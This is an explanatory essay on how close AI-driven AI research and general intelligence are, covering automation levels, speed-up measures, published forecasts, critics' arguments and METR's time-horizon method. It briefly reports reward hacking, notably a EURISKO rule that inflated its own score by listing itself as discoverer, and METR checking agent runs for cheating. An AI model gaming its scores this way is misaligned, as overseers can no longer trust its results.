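# Is AI-driven AI research as far off as critics claim?

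## What would count as general intelligence, and as AI doing AI research?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general intelligence for short, is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Automated AI research is a narrower idea, in which AI systems do all the work of AI researchers and engineers, from ideas to experiments to conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, both say they are moving towards automated research but have not reached it.

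AI research gets special attention because of an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965, which *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

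Critics think both milestones are a long way off. Some say that today's agents (AI models that work through a task by themselves with tools such as a code editor) can't match even an ordinary human technician. Other observers expect automated AI research within a few years, or sooner. The disagreement is about what agents can do now, how fast that is changing, and how much time it leaves, above all for alignment work (research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend).

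Suppose an agent can finish tasks that take a skilled person one hour. A month of skilled work is about 160 hours, which is a bit more than seven doublings away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that task length used to double every seven months and has recently doubled every four. The agent's successors would reach month-long tasks in a little over four years at the older rate, or in under two and a half at the recent one. So a critic can be right about what agents fail at today and still be wrong about the date. The trend can also mislead believers who read it correctly, if it tracks the wrong kind of task.

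### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. In pretraining, engineers run an enormous body of text and code through the network, which predicts each next fragment. After every batch, a program adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently, but it is poor at carrying out the tasks people give it.

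The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes the patterns behind them more likely. When a machine can check the answer, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. His scepticism starts from the point that skill at work a program can grade need not carry over to the other skills self-improvement would require.

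Most of the daily work happens around these two big steps. Researchers try out ideas in small experiments before they commit a large training run to them. They also write evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Evaluations need care because a system can raise its score without doing what the designers wanted to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese technology site, describes an early case in EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in 1981 that could rewrite its own rules. One rule began adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something, and its usefulness score climbed almost to the maximum.

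Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) groups them into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running the training and the hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. O\*NET itself, the standard catalogue of American occupations, is too coarse for this purpose. Its first task for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by pretraining and post-training instead, but decided against it because tasks such as writing experiment code recur at every stage, and because real training has more than two stages.

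Some research tasks matter much more than others. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who judged coding, debugging and monitoring training runs the easiest to automate, and choosing research directions and interpreting results the hardest. Choosing a direction takes relatively few of their hours, but a project's productivity depends on it. The sample is small and now dated. Still, their answers are a reason for caution when a company announces what percentage of its research is automated, because AI could take over most of a researcher's hours without taking over the most important tasks.

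### A ladder of automation

This section uses six of the many possible stages between a chatbot that suggests a line of code and a machine that builds its own successor.

| Rung | What the AI does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Answers questions, drafts code, speeds up parts of a task | Drives the work and reviews everything |
| Research technician | Carries out an experiment that someone else designed, keeps it running, reports the results faithfully | Designs the experiment, fixes the test of success, decides what the result means |
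| Research intern | Takes on a well-defined research task of up to a few days and works out the method | Picks the task, steps in when the agent goes astray, judges the result |
| Automated coder | Does all of the engineering, from prototypes to large-scale infrastructure | Chooses the hypotheses, allots the computing power, interprets the findings |
| Automated researcher | Chooses the questions as well, and takes them from idea to conclusion | Sets the overall aim, supervises, decides whether to scale up, pause or release |
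| Self-sustaining loop | Builds successors that are better than it was at building the next one | Oversees and verifies, as far as people can still follow |

An AI system need not develop these abilities in this order. It might solve a hard three-day problem, as a capable intern would, but then misreport a simple measurement that a good technician would get right.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached the intern level, meaning a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention over the preceding six months. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be able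 to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI describes even that system as working under human supervision, so the company could meet its goal with people still involved in the research.

The automated coder is a separate level because many forecasters expect AI to automate engineering before the rest of research. In the AI 2027 scenario, "superhuman coders" arrive before automated research. Anthropic made roughly the same distinction in June 2026, when it said that its model Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still had large gaps in choosing goals.

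A laboratory can be at several levels of automation at once, so Epoch AI rates each task separately, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 3, a person still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together; at level 4, the person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the same scheme and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

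The highest level is recursive self-improvement, a term people use in different ways. Anthropic applies it to a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. This definition doesn't require the successor to be better at designing and developing AI, though Good's intelligence explosion depends on that improvement. In the stricter sense, recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI so that the improved system is better at making the next improvement.

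AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 system, shows why the difference matters. It mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with each version generating the training games for the next. But people had fixed the rules, the reward and the training procedure, so getting better at board games didn't make it better at designing training. 虎嗅网 finds such bounded loops in current AI agents too, but says there was not sufficient public evidence of the stricter kind by September 2026. Even the stricter kind might stall if each advance is harder to find than the last. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examined whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

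### Uplift, share and acceleration

Uplift is how much faster a person or team works with AI than without it. The share of work is the proportion of tasks, hours or lines of code that AI handles. Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period. News reports often confuse these measures, though some writers carefully distinguish them. For instance, the forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines its levels by the speed-up of research labour and treats the speed-up of overall AI progress separately.

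Suppose a laboratory improves its model in rounds of 40 working days. A researcher spends one day choosing an idea and nine days writing and debugging the code, and then the training run and its evaluation occupy all the chips for 30 days. If agents take over the coding and finish it in one day, AI does work that used to fill nine of the researcher's ten days, a share of 90%. The researcher is ready for the training run after two days instead of ten, an uplift of five. But the round still takes 32 days, so the laboratory completes rounds only 1.25 times as fast as before. Even if choosing and coding took no time, the rounds would go only 1.33 times as fast.

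Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If work that takes a fraction *p* of the time is done *s* times faster, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In the example, *p* is 9/40 and *s* is 9, so the whole process runs 1.25 times faster.

The example understates AI's potential contribution. The researcher could use the eight spare days to choose ideas more carefully, or have agents rewrite the training code so that the run takes fewer days, and progress would then increase by more than a quarter. The increase would be smaller if good ideas were running out. Figures for uplift or share cannot show which of these happens in a real laboratory.

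Estimates of the speedup at Anthropic vary widely. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, employees who answered informal polls estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

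Code counts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, does not think this means eight times as much research. He calculates that if the newer code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone gave researchers an uplift of more than 2x. Some of his colleagues disagree.

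### Two yardsticks

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. METR hired programmers to find out how long people need, as Understanding AI explains, and fits the horizon to models' successes and failures. The result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the November 2025 model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, based on limited test data.

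A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which METR used in its estimate of acceleration. METR warned that the AECI may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

Neither yardstick measures automated research directly. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting progress towards automating AI research.

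### Which milestone comes first?

Automated AI research could well arrive before general intelligence. Much of the work is coding, which AI systems learn quickly through reinforcement learning because programs can check the results. A system might run a laboratory's experiments superbly and still be a poor negotiator or teacher. In a November 2026 forecast that Salvaggio cites, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best people at AI research within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. The length of the gap depends on how well AI research skills transfer to other fields, and Anthropic expects them to carry over to the rest of science.

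AI could also automate many other jobs before it automates AI research. Owen cites a survey in which AI researchers disagreed widely about dates but agreed more that their own occupation is among the harder ones to automate fully. If choosing hypotheses and abandoning dead ends stays difficult, AI might do the work of most accountants, translators and programmers while people still direct research.

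Whether that would count as general intelligence depends on the test, and forecasters use very different ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defines AGI as AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Such a system could still be unable to do AI research. A system that passed a test covering every occupation would have to be able to do it, because AI research is an occupation.

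In either order, the effects could begin before the milestone. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

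## How distant do critics and forecasters say it is, and why?

Published forecasts range from early 2027 to mid-century and later. The best-documented distant ones come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. FRI asked about a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and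 the median superforecaster in 2047.

That "if" makes the date look closer than it is. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and even odds only in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. But the median expert also gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier on the same condition, so someone arguing for alarm could cite the same survey for about a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years.

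Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The AGI question is also slightly odd, because it asks what the panel will come to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute previously corrected an error in how *Introducing LEAP* framed a similar question, which depended on the panel's own later verdict, after readers pointed it out.

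AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at AI conferences, got an earlier date. In December 2024, its respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecasts in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a stronger kind, the "first general AI system".

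People inside the companies give nearer dates. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is a goal, and The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it. Anthropic had made an even bolder prediction in March 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's advice to the US government, in which Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 and defined it as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who wrote the post, was sceptical.

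### What changed after METR's November report

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, revises its dates every few months, so its forecasts show how much one piece of evidence can change people's estimates. Its members forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

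In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtract one from the current coding uplift at the AI companies to get the part that AI adds, and assume that this part keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

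The date depends heavily on the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. If today's uplift is only 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the added part needs almost nine doublings and the date slips to spring 2030. Brendan Halstead thought the group's full model was overconfident and lowered its estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says openly that the group bases its final views only partly on its models.

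On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his own median had been around 2030.

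The group projected the AIs' research taste (their skill at picking promising experiments) and got July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its research gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, had a median of February 2027. Several of these results start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic's staff reported about themselves, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

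Another reason for caution is that the group now estimates a 1.7x speedup in progress from METR's work, but before the report even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. The group's model may have been wrong, or the new estimate may be too high, which METR's own wide range allows.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also extended Anthropic's ratings. Zvi quotes his result that Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. Earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had expected something like AGI in three to four years if the trend continued, and in one to two if it accelerated. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version, calculated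 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, and called this the naive extrapolation.

Zvi thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing came close by the end of 2028. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the extrapolations altogether, because figures from inside OpenAI and Google show agents succeeding reliably only on tasks that take minutes.

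| Who and when | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (medians) | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists (80% likely) |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 (even odds) | Science continues without major disruption |
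| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 (median) | Must pass all the tests in the question |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 (median) | Must pass an easier set of tests |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) | None stated at the time |
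| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | A goal, not a forecast |
| Todd, quoted by Zvi, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research; then near-full automation | Mid-2027; end of 2027 | The trend in Anthropic's own ratings continues |
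| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Forecast dates depend a lot on what a system is required to do. Two Metaculus forecasts from the same month give dates four years apart. The earlier date is for a system that can, among other things, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The later one also requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A forecaster could expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 and still doubt that anyone will have demonstrated the car assembly by then.

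*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports on a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. Their forecasts gave even odds that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about machines that can fully take over every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the difference of almost seventy years came from the wording.

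Dates for the automated coder also need to be kept separate from dates for the automated researcher. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gave a 15% chance that a superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, it estimated that getting from one to the other would take a median of four years of ordinary human research, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. The scenario shortens this to months only because it assumes AI does much of the work.

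But differing definitions can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. The AI that Lifland and colleagues expect to automate all white-collar work would have to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as FRI's test of skill. They put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, while the median FRI expert's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. FRI's conditions on price, commercial release and the panel's agreement might add a few years, but hardly decades. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and some members would presumably give earlier dates now. Even so, a large disagreement about AI itself remains. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which people disagree about what the same measurements of AI research skill imply.

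### Are language models the wrong kind of system?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts from how quickly people and animals learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because years of watching the world have already taught them how objects move. LeCun wants machines to acquire such a "world model" and use it to predict what an action would do before taking it. He would train them to predict an abstract description of what comes next, since no system can predict every detail of a scene.

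In later talks he added a mathematical argument against systems that write one fragment at a time. Suppose each fragment has a small chance *e* of introducing an error the system can't recover from. An answer of *n* fragments then avoids such errors with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 fragments succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 fragments almost never does. On this view, more training could lower *e*, but long enough pieces of work would still almost certainly fail.

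The calculation is right if mistakes are independent and nobody can undo them. But an agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again, so its success depends on how often it makes mistakes that it fails to notice and fix. That rate has fallen fast enough that the length of software tasks agents complete has grown by a large factor in a year. LeCun's argument is stronger for work where no test reveals mistakes, because an error on the first day can go unnoticed and spoil the rest of a month's work.

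Progress also continued, which one would not expect if the method were exhausted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. LeCun could fairly reply that this only shows fast progress on tests that suit language models. Still, companies have added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools to the original text predictors without starting again. If a world model turns out to be indispensable, they may be able to add that too, and LeCun's point about the missing part would then not show that AGI is far off.

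His examples come mostly from the physical world, so the argument is strongest against forecasts that require robots or a broad, humanlike understanding of everyday life. But AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and an agent can improve a training program without knowing how to drive.

### Models that don't learn on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He thought current AI lacked several things, including continual learning. A new employee makes mistakes in the first week, remembers the corrections and is far more useful by the sixth month. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it loses what it works out in one session unless someone, or the model itself, writes it down and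 includes it in the next session's input.

Karpathy also saw agents cope badly with unfamiliar work. While he was writing nanochat, a small chatbot built from scratch, they kept misreading his code because it was unconventional. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued something similar for decades. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and poorly on cases that don't. More data covers more cases, but situations outside the data keep arising.

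One reply to Karpathy is that written notes may be enough. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), describes an arrangement in which manager agents break a large project into short tasks, worker agents carry them out, and all keep records so thorough that no single agent has to remember the whole project. Human projects already work this way to some extent. Cotra doubts that it will work completely, because people also rely on a feel for the bigger picture that is never written down in the tickets. A commenter on Todd's post similarly argued that a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks can't automatically plan and guide a project with a million lines of code.

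Companies can also train the next model on what the last one didn't know. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026. With a new model every month or two, a company can add lessons from its own work to the weights fairly quickly. This is slower than an employee learning from a mistake the same day, and people still have a large say in what goes into the training, but it may be good enough for an AI company automating its own research. A law firm or a hospital can't retrain a frontier model every two months to suit its needs, so the lack of continual learning probably matters more for general intelligence than for automated AI research.

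The evidence on Marcus's argument is mixed, and forecasting shows this unusually well because a model can't have memorised the answer to a question about next month. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, when FRI gave AI systems conditional questions (if this party wins, how likely is a market crash?), they did significantly worse, apparently because they hadn't fully understood the question format. People who can answer ordinary questions seldom have that trouble. Experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

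Marcus's objection therefore applies to any definition of AGI that covers nearly every occupation, since a single persistent weakness would be enough for a system to fall short. It also applies to full automation of AI research, to the extent that choosing a new direction requires working on unfamiliar problems. It is a weak objection to the automated coder, because most engineering at an AI company consists of variations on what engineers have done before.

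### Can adoption hold everything back?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if models keep improving quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing new AI methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Its main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators insist on evidence.

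Evidence from outside the AI companies supports this well. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had changed earnings and hours by less than 1% among Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations. Their data end in 2024, before capable agents existed, but adoption was still patchy two years later. In Zvi's *AI #193*, Samuel Hammond puts adoption at only about half of the Fortune 500, with very low spending. In the same post, Dean Ball of OpenAI says he still meets Fortune 100 firms with no coding agents. When Flexport's chief executive asked a large European logistics company how it was using AI, the company said German works councils wouldn't allow it.

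None of this slows down a company that uses its own model to write its own code. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to persuade a regulator or retrain a sceptical workforce, and they can give their staff a new model before anybody else has it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a laboratory is an organisation too, with experiments to wait for and decisions to make, but bottlenecks inside research are a separate question. Their historical evidence is about the wider economy, so it strongly supports expecting a long gap between AI that could do most office jobs and AI that does them, but only weakly supports expecting automated AI research to take decades.

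Some forecasters estimate separately when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and when it will actually do it. One forecast debated by Astral Codex Ten readers gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and separately estimated how long it would then take for AI to do half of those jobs in practice. One commenter combined the two estimates and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs by 2030. A person can therefore consistently expect AGI soon and mass replacement of office workers much later.

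### Who has been right so far?

Forecasters without a stake in short timelines have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast a long list of events. One was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3% (FRI, 2025).

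AI has continued to progress faster than many forecasters expected. The spring 2026 panel also predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recalls an earlier disagreement in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Cowen's prediction proved correct for traditional forecasting questions.

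The most dramatic forecasting miss may be in mathematics. The experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous open problems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar prize. In late November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This is a newsletter report, and mathematicians will want to study both the proof and the exact statement the computer checked before accepting it. If the proof holds, AI took one year of the fifteen or so that the experts had allowed.

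Forecasters who follow AI closely have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that by December AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she decided that more than 100 hours by the end of the year was more likely. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years. According to Zvi, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate was far higher, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although the top of Greenblatt's range just meets the bottom of METR's. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

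People who expect AI-driven research soon have also made forecasts that proved too optimistic. Todd calculated that Mythos should manage tasks of around six hours at 80% success and called this a key thing to watch, but METR's figure was about half that. Metaculus's forecast date for the first general AI system moved from 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, the figure was a little over 80% even at Anthropic.

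AI 2027 is the most detailed forecast that anyone can check. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the scenario in April 2025. Coding agents become good enough to greatly speed up AI research in 2027, an intelligence explosion occurs in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 by then. The supporting calculations left much more uncertainty than the title suggests. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of Lifland's models forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder in 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. A revised version a month later gave 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052.

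Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August, depending on which measures they counted. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's uplift to research, which drives the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had overtaken the prediction. The scenario also got some of the politics wrong. It had China merging its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened by August.

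Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two grades use different measures, so progress could be behind AI 2027 on most of its predictions and ahead on AI-driven acceleration. The difference between the grades is also a reason to give any single revision little weight. Kokotajlo's expected date moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, as new evidence arrived. FRI's panel, which expects much slower progress, moved in the same direction in 2026. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, where 8 means the technology of the century, the superforecasters who answered both surveys rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts from 7.86 to 8.06.

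Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. By his count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months, which fits Amodei's prediction about code well. Todd's own forecasts were among those he scored, and he chose a period of unusually fast progress. More importantly, nearly all the forecasts were about test results and products a year or two ahead. Correctly predicting an olympiad medal is some evidence of good judgement about AI, but AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its date has been proved right. The closest test is Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI, which runs out in early 2027.

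## How long a task can an agent finish, and what does the trend predict?

Many of the forecasts that expect AI-driven AI research sooner rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can finish about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model METR had reported on by May 2026 had a time horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, agents will reach month-long tasks in spring 2027. The weight that date deserves depends on how METR calculates the hours and what kind of task it uses.

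### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. It combined three sets of tasks: 66 very short ones; HCAST, a larger collection covering software, machine learning and cybersecurity; and RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest about 16 hours.

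METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one programmer finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. When METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

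To build an agent, METR connects a model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. METR adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Programs score the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated or ran out of its budget.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

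P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

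### One model, several headlines

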